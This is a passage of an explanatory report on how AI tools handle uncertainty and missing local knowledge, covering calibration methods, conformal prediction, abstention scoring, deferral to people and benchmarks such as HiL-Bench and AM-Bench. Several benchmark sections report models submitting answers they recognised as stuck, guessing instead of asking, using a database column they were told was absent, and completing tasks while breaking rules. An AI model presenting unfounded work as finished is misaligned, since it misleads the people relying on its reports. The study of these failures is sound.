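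It also normally requires outcomes, which a new site may not have. Luo and colleagues try to avoid this requirement with a method called SupportCal. Developers first train a language model on general text, then train it further to follow instructions, and this post-training tends to make it overconfident. SupportCal chooses the τ that brings the finished model's probabilities closest to those of the earlier version. A question counts for less if the two versions rank different answers highest, unless the earlier version and other pretrained models also give the finished model's answer substantial support. On the medical questions, Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 23 points to under 3. This would be an easy way to reduce general overconfidence at a new plant. It can't make up for missing local knowledge, because the earlier version has no data on the plant's pumps either.

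### Training the model to be less sure

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence without removing the cause of the miscalibration. Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers and receives 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. This reward does not depend on confidence, and almost none of the sampled answers had moderate confidence for training to reinforce. Yaldiz and colleagues added a separate target for the final answer token. Training pushes that token's probability towards 1 after a right answer, and pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over all the options after a wrong one.

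For the 8-billion-parameter model on the commonsense questions, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 80.5% | 16.8 |
| Supervised, on correct answers only | 81.3% | 6.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 14.8 |
| Calibration-aware reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 10.6 |

The calibration-aware model had the highest accuracy (95.6%) and the lowest ECE (1.8 points) on science questions that were not part of the training. On the questions it was trained for, supervised training gave better-calibrated scores. One reason may be that the new target builds in some overconfidence. With two options and a model that is right 90% of the time, the targets for the chosen option average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. The method is promising for multiple-choice decisions such as "run" or "inspect", but Yaldiz and colleagues didn't test it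 on open-ended advice.

Open-ended advice has the further difficulty that one answer can mix sound and unsound claims. The assistant's advice might include four: vibration has risen, the pattern suggests too little grease, this bearing takes grease, and regreasing it will bring the vibration down. A single score of 80% doesn't tell the fitter which of them to check. Claim-level calibration, which Abbasli and colleagues studied, gives each claim its own score:

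1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own.
2. A verifier, which may be the same model, gives each claim a confidence score, ver.
3. The software may also sample further answers and compute freq, the share of them that contain the claim.
4. It combines the two as α × freq + (1 − α) × ver, with α chosen on separate test questions.
5. It recalibrates the combined scores.

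On the trivia questions, this gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an ECE of 0.6 points, compared with 9.6 for temperature scaling of whole answers. But it ranked answers less well, with a right answer scoring higher than a wrong one 62% of the time, compared with 77% for the original scores.

Abbasli and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions and false premises. GPT-4o's ECE under the claim-level method rose to 41 points there, compared with 12 for temperature scaling and 11 for cross-examination, in which a model questions the answer in search of contradictions. They explain the rise by saying that GPT-4o makes fluent, confident claims based on the false premise, and that the scores repeat its mistake. "How often should I grease this bearing?" has a false premise if the bearing is sealed. Their explanation is plausible, but their figures don't confirm it. They also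 report an average error rate of 0.2% among accepted answers in this test, which suggests that nearly every answer counted as correct. If so, a gap of 41 points would mean too little confidence rather than too much. Their advice to add an outside source of evidence makes sense for the pump either way, since a verifier that reads the same records would confirm that the bearing takes grease.

### Prediction ranges with a guarantee

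Conformal prediction puts a range around any model's prediction, wide enough to contain the true value at a chosen rate. Suppose the assistant predicts how many days a pump will run before it needs repair, and the engineers have kept back 99 past cases from its training. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction:

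1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, here 10%.
2. For each of the n cases kept back, compute the error R_i, the distance between the prediction and the true value Y_i.
3. Sort the errors and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest of the 99.
4. For a new pump with inputs X, report the range C(X) from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

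The method guarantees that

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. When the engineers rank the new pump's error with the 99 old ones, it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The range contains the true value if the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest old one. This happens when the new error takes one of the first 90 places, which has a 90 in 100 chance. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so it holds for a poor one too, though the ranges will be wide.

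This guarantee is strong given how little it assumes, but it covers only the average over all pumps. Suppose 90 of the 99 old cases had original bearings, and the assistant's predictions for them were never more than 6 days out. The other nine had sealed bearings that nobody recorded, and each failed at least 20 days before the predicted date. The 90th smallest error is then 6 days or less, so every new pump gets a range of about 6 days either side of its predicted date. If a tenth of new pumps have sealed bearings, the range will be right for nearly all the pumps with original bearings and none of those with sealed ones, and overall coverage will be about 90%, as guaranteed. At the second plant, where 40% of the bearings are sealed, exchangeability fails and overall coverage drops to about 60%.

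Barber and colleagues make the same point about patients. A doctor's predicted ranges for the fall in blood pressure could be right for 95% of patients overall and for nobody under 25. A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people with their own characteristics, called conditional coverage:

P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

Earlier work had proved that no method can guarantee this for continuous inputs without further assumptions, unless its ranges are infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve it is to give everyone a 99.5% range. Even if all the misses then fall in a single group of 10%, that group has a miss rate of 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better. However, a useful guarantee is possible for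 a limited collection of groups that the engineers define beforehand, such as patients with similar characteristics.

The engineers could compute a separate q for each bearing type only if the plant recorded the types. Even perfect conditional coverage wouldn't help, because pumps with different bearings can have identical readings, and ranges that cover 90% of the pumps with those readings can still miss all the sealed ones. The crude method does protect hidden groups, because it doesn't require knowing which pumps belong to them. To guarantee 90% coverage for any hidden group that makes up a tenth of the pumps, the engineers would need 99% ranges. With 99 old cases, q would then be the largest error, so every pump would get a range of at least 20 days either side, which is useless for planning a week's repairs. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes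 later work that comes closer to conditional coverage by assuming more, for instance that the errors come from a mixture of distributions. Swapped bearings do produce a mixture, but the assistant would still need an input that indicated which type of bearing a pump had.

### When abstaining pays

Once a tool has a confidence score, someone has to decide how low it can go before the tool should decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, derive the threshold from the cost of a mistake. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), for some t between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

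c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence; with a penalty of 3, above 75%; and with a penalty of 9, above 90%.

The plant's costs, 10 for an inspection and 50 for a failure, imply a threshold in the same way. If the assistant abstains by sending the pump for inspection, then advising the plant to run the pump instead saves 10 if the pump is safe and loses 40 if it fails. The loss is four times the gain, so t/(1 − t) = 4 and t is 80%. The rule is correct, but its decisions can only be as good as the score it uses, and the assistant's score of 90% clears the threshold for every pump, including those with sealed bearings.

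Most tests of language models set the penalty for wrong answers at zero. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Such scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification. Developers choose between models and training methods partly on these scores, which encourages guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

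For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring would change which methods look good. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. This reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the same method outscored the plain model at every penalty. The plain models were badly overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Newer models may well do better, but this is direct evidence that telling a model the penalties wasn't enough to make it abstain when it should.

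Kalai and colleagues also explain why facts that appear only once in the training data are a particular problem. Before post-training, a well-calibrated language model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Many of a plant's facts don't appear at all. Better scoring could teach a model to abstain when someone asks for one of them, such as the part number of a bearing. It is less likely to help when the right answer depends on a local fact that nobody asks about. Kalai and colleagues leave out errors that depend on context outside the prompt, as when a user asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. The advice to regrease the sealed bearing is an error of this kind, because it is a good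 answer to the prompt and only someone at the pump could tell that it is wrong.

### Passing the case to a person

An abstention rule considers only how likely the tool is to be right. That is too little to decide whether to hand a case over, because the person may do no better. Learning to defer adds an estimate of the person's accuracy. In a 2020 paper, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model and a deferral rule together. If all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when

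P(person right | X) > P(tool right | X)

Under this rule, a tool hands a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right. If asking takes time or money, the person's advantage must be large enough to justify it. The tool may therefore keep a case on which it is only 60% confident, because people do worse on such cases, and hand over one on which it is 90% confident, because a fitter is right even more often.

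This last possibility makes deferral more useful for local knowledge than the other methods. In the pump example, a fitter who knows which bearings are sealed and predicts failure for those is correct on 960 of the 1,000 pumps, compared with 900 for the assistant. The deferral rule can't identify the 100 sealed bearings either, but it can learn that fitters do better on this type of alert and send all such alerts to a fitter. It can learn this without knowing why fitters do better, so it needs no field for bearing type.

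The deferral rule has to be learned from past cases that record the inputs, the fitter's own judgement and what happened to the pump. Few maintenance systems keep all three. If the fitter saw the assistant's advice before he gave his view, the record doesn't show what he would have said alone. If he replaced the bearing, nobody will find out whether the pump would have failed. There also have to be enough cases. In 50 alerts, the fitter would correct the assistant about four times and wrongly contradict it about once, which could easily be chance. In 500 alerts, the figures would be about 40 and 10, and the engineers could be fairly sure that he has knowledge the assistant lacks. If he left, they would have to start collecting cases again, because the estimate describes the people whose judgements were recorded, and his replacement may not know about the bearings.

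## Benchmarks that withhold information from the model

A language model can also ask for a fact it lacks, and developers say it should. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, told them to ask a clarifying question rather than guess when a user's request is markedly unclear. It also ranked a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. The 2025 versions add that a model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking, and that it can often attempt the task and state its assumptions. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to acknowledge when it doesn't know something. It also asks Claude to look for ways to put a question to a person during long tasks without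 stopping work.

Both companies leave the model to judge whether something is unclear. A request for advice on a vibrating pump can be clear without mentioning that the bearing is sealed, so a model could follow either document and still recommend greasing it. Researchers test this judgement by taking a task that models can do, removing some of the information, and recording whether the model asks, warns or guesses.

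### Tasks that come with their context

Many well-known tests give the model all the information it needs. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the comparison, to be at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of cases.

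The test excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and each prompt gives the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding this context often takes effort in real work. Their headline figure therefore measures how well a model performs after someone else has gathered the local facts.

They also ran a smaller experiment with prompts that averaged 42% of their original length. The short prompts no longer explained where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower than before, and it struggled in particular to work out the context. This is useful but limited evidence about local knowledge. The model still had the attached files, so a more thorough search could have recovered some of what the prompts left out. Graders who expected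 a certain format may also have marked down a reasonable alternative.

### Gaps that a model cannot guess

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested more directly whether models ask. They work at Scale AI, which sells data services to AI developers. They took 150 software tasks from a benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from one called BIRD. In a database task, the model has to turn a question in plain English into SQL, a language for querying databases. Trained annotators then planted three to five "blockers" in each task, gaps that prevent a correct solution until someone fills them. The 1,131 blockers are of three types:

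- Missing information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nobody has defined how quick.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). "Countries in the Middle East" covers different countries for different users.
- Contradictory information (22%). A request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

Many of these blockers are local definitions, much like what one plant counts as a critical pump. Most become apparent only after the model has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could inspect the databases, and 11% when it had only the text of the tasks.

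The model can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. According to Scale AI's results page for the test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the model that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve itself. The "person" is another language model with a list of the blockers and their answers. It returns the answer if a question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

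Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalises a model that asks about everything. If a task has five blockers and a model resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

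In the results below, a model passes a task if at least one of three runs produces a correct solution:

| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
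| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

GPT-5.3-Codex averaged only one question per database task, while Gemini averaged 6.6, many of them too broad to count. Every model resolved fewer than half of the blockers in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fill gaps with the usual choice without asking. A maintenance assistant with extensive knowledge of ordinary bearings might do the same.

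Some failures were worse than poor guesses. In one database task, the background notes said that the live database had no column called "economic_resilience", but GPT-5.4 used that column anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".

In the post announcing *HiL-Bench* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues report that in 9 of 20 failures of one class (45%), Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Claude had no ask_human tool in those runs. With the tool, the figure was 8 of 20, which is more informative because Claude could have asked for help.

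Elsewhere in the paper, and in the announcement, the best pass rates with ask_human are 38% for database tasks and 12% for software tasks, instead of 39.3% and 9.4%. Later results matter more than these discrepancies. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 passed 29%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, and on software tasks the pass rate rose from 1% to 32%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%, three points more than Opus 4.6, but this difference is within the margin of error of about five points that Scale AI gives for each. All of these models now have successors, which may well do better.

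### How much of the fall comes from the design

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models without ask_human passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model could usually solve it when given all the answers. They also rejected any blocker whose answer an experienced developer might guess, such as retrying a failed connection three times. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 5.3% on the database tasks is therefore about what a model would get if it never asked. The score does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary work, where the usual choice is often right.

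A model also has to resolve every blocker to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of those in the database tasks, which have about four each. If finding one blocker made it no more or less likely to find another, the chance of resolving all four in one run would be

0.612⁴ ≈ 0.14

With three independent runs, the chance that at least one resolves all four blockers is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%. That is close to the 39.3% of tasks that Claude passed, so missing about four blockers in ten is enough to explain most of the fall from 90.7%. To resolve all four in 90% of single runs, a model would need to find 97% of blockers.

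The assumption of independence is rough. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 should have passed fewer than 1% of the database tasks, but it passed 17.3%, probably because the blockers it found were concentrated in a few tasks. For a plant, recall is more informative than the pass rate, because it doesn't depend on how many gaps the testers put into each task. Recall was low for models explicitly told to ask, which left between 39% and 86% of the gaps in the database tasks unresolved.

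### Missing goals and missing rules

HiL-Bench mixes different kinds of gaps. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated them by writing seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete. In each of the other six, one type of information is either ambiguous or missing: the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and sources to use) or the constraints (which actions the rules allow). They tested five models in four harnesses, which are the software that gives a model its context and carries out its actions. They ran every combination of model, harness and task version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

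| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, estimated with answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
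| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three cases. When the goal was missing, agents usually left the task unfinished, which someone would at least notice. The unfinished tasks partly reflect good behaviour, because an agent that stopped to ask got no reply and was counted as not finishing.

The result for missing rules is more worrying. Agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. Of all the results from these benchmarks, this is the closest to the sealed bearing, because the work looks complete and the agent gives no sign that anything is missing. The benchmark's design partly explains why no finished run complied, since the tasks include tools that break the rules and an agent can't follow a rule that nobody has mentioned. But the agents could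 have asked whether any restrictions applied, and they rarely did.

The last column estimates what answers would have been worth. For each run in which an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced the result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version:

J′ = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, and F is the average success rate with complete information. The estimate is generous because it assumes that any question, however vague, recovers all the missing information. Even so, the success rate for tasks with a missing goal rises only to 36.6%, less than half the rate for complete tasks.

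How often an agent asks depends heavily on its harness, the software around the model. Averaged over the incomplete tasks, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A plant that buys its model from a large developer can't retrain it, but its engineers may be able to change the harness.

Pu and colleagues built an earlier benchmark of this kind, LHAW, also in 2026. They removed goals, constraints, inputs or context from long tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and gave agents a tool for asking the user. They sorted the versions by whether an agent that doesn't ask fails, produces something valid that the user didn't want, or succeeds anyway. The last group makes LHAW more like ordinary work than HiL-Bench is, because many missing details don't matter and an agent should learn not to ask about them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask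 Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pu and colleagues found GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and gained least from each one, while Gemini models asked too few.

### When an answer comes too late

Even a good question has little value if the agent asks it after doing the damage. Gulati and colleagues, who work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, measured how quickly answers lose their value. They took 84 of the LHAW tasks and stopped agents from asking anything. Instead, they supplied the missing fact themselves after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps that the model normally needed. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require calls to other software, the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three runs were:

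| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, such as which file to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

An agent that has misunderstood the goal wastes nearly all its work, so an answer about the goal helps most in the first few steps. A missing input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent can sometimes find it by searching. The samples are small (18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs), so the exact shape of the decline in the value of answers is uncertain.

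Gulati and colleagues also claim that an agent that gets an answer after the midpoint does worse than one that never gets an answer. Their results support this for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas but not in general. On software repairs, agents that learned the goal at the 90% mark solved 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that models ask about goals far too late. This may be right, but these sessions used tasks from a different benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. Those tasks were so hard that agents solved only 20% of the goal-related ones even with full instructions,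 and an early answer made no measurable difference. The evidence that late questions hurt results comes from MCP-Atlas, where nobody observed when the models would ask.

Timing also matters for the maintenance assistant. It can ask about the bearing before it gives advice, but a reply that arrives after the fitter has pumped in the grease comes too late to help.

### Noticing that something is missing

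A model has to notice a gap before it can ask about it, and some benchmarks test only this step. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu and colleagues gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked which parts were gone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure combining precision and recall, though the texts were only about 5,000 tokens long. Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle because they work by relating the tokens in their input to one another, and a deleted passage leaves no token to relate to. Scores improved when a placeholder marked each gap. This supports the compulsory field for bearing type, provided it stays visibly blank until somebody checks the pump. The models tested are now old, but they had an easier task than the assistant, which has no complete copy of the records to compare with its own.

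In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer, for example because they omit something or rest on a false premise. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, although it usually makes them better at solving problems. This may be partly because the training normally scores answers in the way that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

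*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models' stated confidence changes when clinical information is missing, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers first added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Average confidence hardly changed, going from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 81% to 80% for GPT-5. There was little reason for it to fall, because the questions still contained all the clinical facts and the models' accuracy hardly changed either. Tahermazandarani and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

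In the second experiment, they removed the correct option from each question and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place:

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 97% | 82.8% |
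| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | nearly 100% | 76.0% |

High confidence here means above 80%. These results are poor, and the two small models were almost certain of answers that could not be right. GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but it was 12 points less confident than on the ordinary questions, so a confidence threshold would catch more of its mistakes.

However, the experiment doesn't really test how a model handles missing clinical information, because the description of the patient was still complete. A doctor who knew the right answer would object that it wasn't on the list, and might well refuse to say that the information was insufficient. To test for the missing information that matters in a clinic, the researchers would have to remove a fact about the patient, such as a drug allergy, and see whether the model asked about it.

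### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tried to improve a model's questions by training Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on 120 of their tasks. Each question earned 0.3 points if it targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 if it didn't. At the end of the task, the model also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found. Elfeki and colleagues report that on 30 tasks held back from training, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points for database work and 17 for software, and the model solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

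The transfer is encouraging, because a model that had merely learned which database terms tend to lack a definition would gain nothing from this on software tasks. But all the tasks have the same basic design. Each contains at least three blockers, so the model never practised on a task that needed no questions. The rewards also make questions cheap. In a task with four blockers, finding one more is worth 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, so a question with probability p of finding one has an expected reward of

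0.55p − 0.1(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is more than about 15%. A plant where each question interrupts a fitter might need a higher threshold. Scale AI also benefits if developers conclude that solving the problem requires more training, and the announcement ends by offering to match readers' projects with its experts.

A smaller model can learn to ask well too. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, which has 8 billion parameters, to write questions about incomplete bug reports before a separate agent attempts the repair. The training rewarded questions that the report didn't already answer, that were specific to the problem, that a user could answer, and that asked for the kind of information most closely associated with successful repairs. Another model played the user, with the complete report to answer from. The results on 250 reports were:

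| Questions written by | Repairs that succeeded | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI made only three more repairs than GPT-5, so the two performed about equally, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for questions that a user could answer, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. Even with this reward, only 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the complete report, about the same share as for GPT-5.

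In the same study, users could usually answer a request for something they could see or do, such as "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it crashed), but they usually couldn't answer questions about the program's internal workings. Asking for things people can see or do might also help with Collins's mismatched saliences, since a fitter who wouldn't think to mention the swap can still read out the part number on the bearing.

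### Gaps that a tester can plant

A tester who withholds a fact from the model already knows the fact and knows that it matters. At the plant, nobody had connected the sealed bearing with the assistant's advice, so nobody would have put it on a list of blockers. HiL-Bench also excludes the strangest local facts, because its annotators had to reject any requirement that no reasonable engineer would consider. That rule would probably exclude the night shift's habit of borrowing parts from the standby pump.

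Planted gaps also tend to leave traces. A question about "overcrowded" schools contains an undefined word, which a careful model can notice. The pump's records have no visible gap, because the parts list names a bearing, though the wrong one. HiL-Bench's contradictory blockers are more like the pump case, but the model can find both of the conflicting statements, whereas the only information that contradicts the parts list is in the fitter's memory.

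The simulated person is also more helpful than most real people. It replies at once and nearly always answers a well-aimed question fully and correctly, whereas a real fitter may be off shift or may have forgotten which pump he worked on. Every blocker in HiL-Bench must have a single correct answer, so none can represent two managers who disagree about whether to risk the bearing to meet Friday's order.

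A plant could build a more realistic test from its own history. Its engineers would look for past cases in which a fact was discovered late and changed the decision, and restore the records to what they were when the decision was first made. They would then give each case to the tool, with someone who knows the fact available to answer its questions, and mix in ordinary cases to see how often it asks unnecessary questions. The gaps in such a test would have occurred in real work, though it could include only those that somebody eventually discovered.

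## Tests of confidence and grounding on industrial data

The gaps in a plant's own records occur naturally, so tests on those records avoid one weakness of benchmarks with planted gaps. Researchers have tested AI tools on data from machines, power grids and cloud services. Some of these tests measure calibration or grounding, but most measure only accuracy. A tool's statements are grounded when they rest on evidence about the case at hand rather than on what is usual for similar machines.

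### Checking the evidence before the diagnosis

When a cloud service fails, an on-call engineer has to find the root cause, and a wrong suggestion wastes time while customers wait. In *PACE*, Zhang, Las-Casas and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using more than 100,000 incidents at Microsoft. GPT-4 proposed root causes after reading similar past incidents, and 43.4% of its proposals were correct. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. The model recommended new firmware, but the cause was an error in how the operating system numbered groups of processors.

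OpenAI didn't release GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Zhang and colleagues estimated confidence from further GPT-4 answers. Their method, PACE-LM, works as follows:

1. Software fetches the most similar past incidents, about 15 on average, with their known causes.
2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents give enough evidence to explain the new one. After each analysis it answers yes or no several times. If 9 of 12 answers are yes, the evidence score is 75%.
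3. GPT-4 then analyses the proposed cause and rates its truthfulness, its support from past incidents and its usefulness to an engineer. The average rating is the cause score.
4. Software combines the two scores into a confidence level. It chooses the cut-offs between levels that give the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on 2,000 other incidents.

The ECE on 3,000 test incidents, in percentage points, was:

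| Model that proposed the cause | Both scores, recalibrated | Cause score only, recalibrated | Both scores, not recalibrated | Cause score only, not recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.2 | 15.7 | 11.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three past incidents | 8.4 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 32.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, as many as would fit | 5.3 | 15.6 | 11.2 | 35.5 |

Asking about the evidence roughly halved the error for GPT-4's proposals, even after recalibration. When the evidence score was low, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too highly and right ones too low, so a low score was a useful warning not to trust the rating. The published version, *LM-PACE* (2024), reports that the full method cut the ECE to 31% of the level under direct prompting.

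Every column in the table uses past incidents, so the table doesn't show how much they improve calibration. Zhang and colleagues argue that without past incidents the model falls back on general knowledge and superficial similarities, but they give no calibration error for that condition. A related Microsoft study, *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024), concerns the diagnosis rather than the confidence attached to it.

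A low ECE doesn't show whether the scores separate good proposals from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to compare the proposals that had at least 80% confidence with the actual causes. The labellers judged 86% of these proposals clearly or very similar, about twice GPT-4's overall rate of correct proposals. The two figures come from different marking methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the high-confidence proposals were better. A weakness of the study is that GPT-4, which proposed the causes and rated them, also marked most of the other test cases, using a pass mark that the researchers had set from human labels.

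The evidence score would probably not catch the sealed bearing, because PACE-LM can detect that a fault has no close precedent but not that the precedents are misleading. A plant with dozens of past cases of under-greased bearings would appear to have plenty of evidence about this pump, and those cases would justify a yes from GPT-4.

### Questions about sensors, faults and repairs

Maintenance researchers have mostly tested language models on multiple-choice questions. IBM's *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) contains 8,296 such questions about ten kinds of industrial machine. A typical question asks which sensor is most relevant to a rotor winding fault in an electric motor. The answer, current, is general engineering knowledge, so the benchmark tests knowledge that a tool should have before a plant starts using it.

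In the benchmark's uncertainty test, models had to select three options on average to include the right answer 90% of the time. The 2,667 questions with a single right answer average about four options each, so if the test used those, the selections ruled out only about one option per question.

*FailureSensorIQ* also reports that performance fell by 5% to 20% when the researchers altered the questions. According to *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025), the simple alteration renames the option letters, and the complex one also rewords the question. Neither changes the knowledge a model needs, so the fall suggests that some of the original correct answers depended on wording or layout.

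In July 2026, Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, used the single-answer questions to compare two ways of giving a tool engineering knowledge. One was retrieval without any language model. For each option, software looks up the most similar training examples in which that option was right and in which it was wrong, then computes

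score = average similarity to right examples − 0.75 × average similarity to wrong examples

and chooses the option with the highest score. The other way was fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on examples of the task. Damarla and Zhu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,133 questions and tested everything on the remaining 534:

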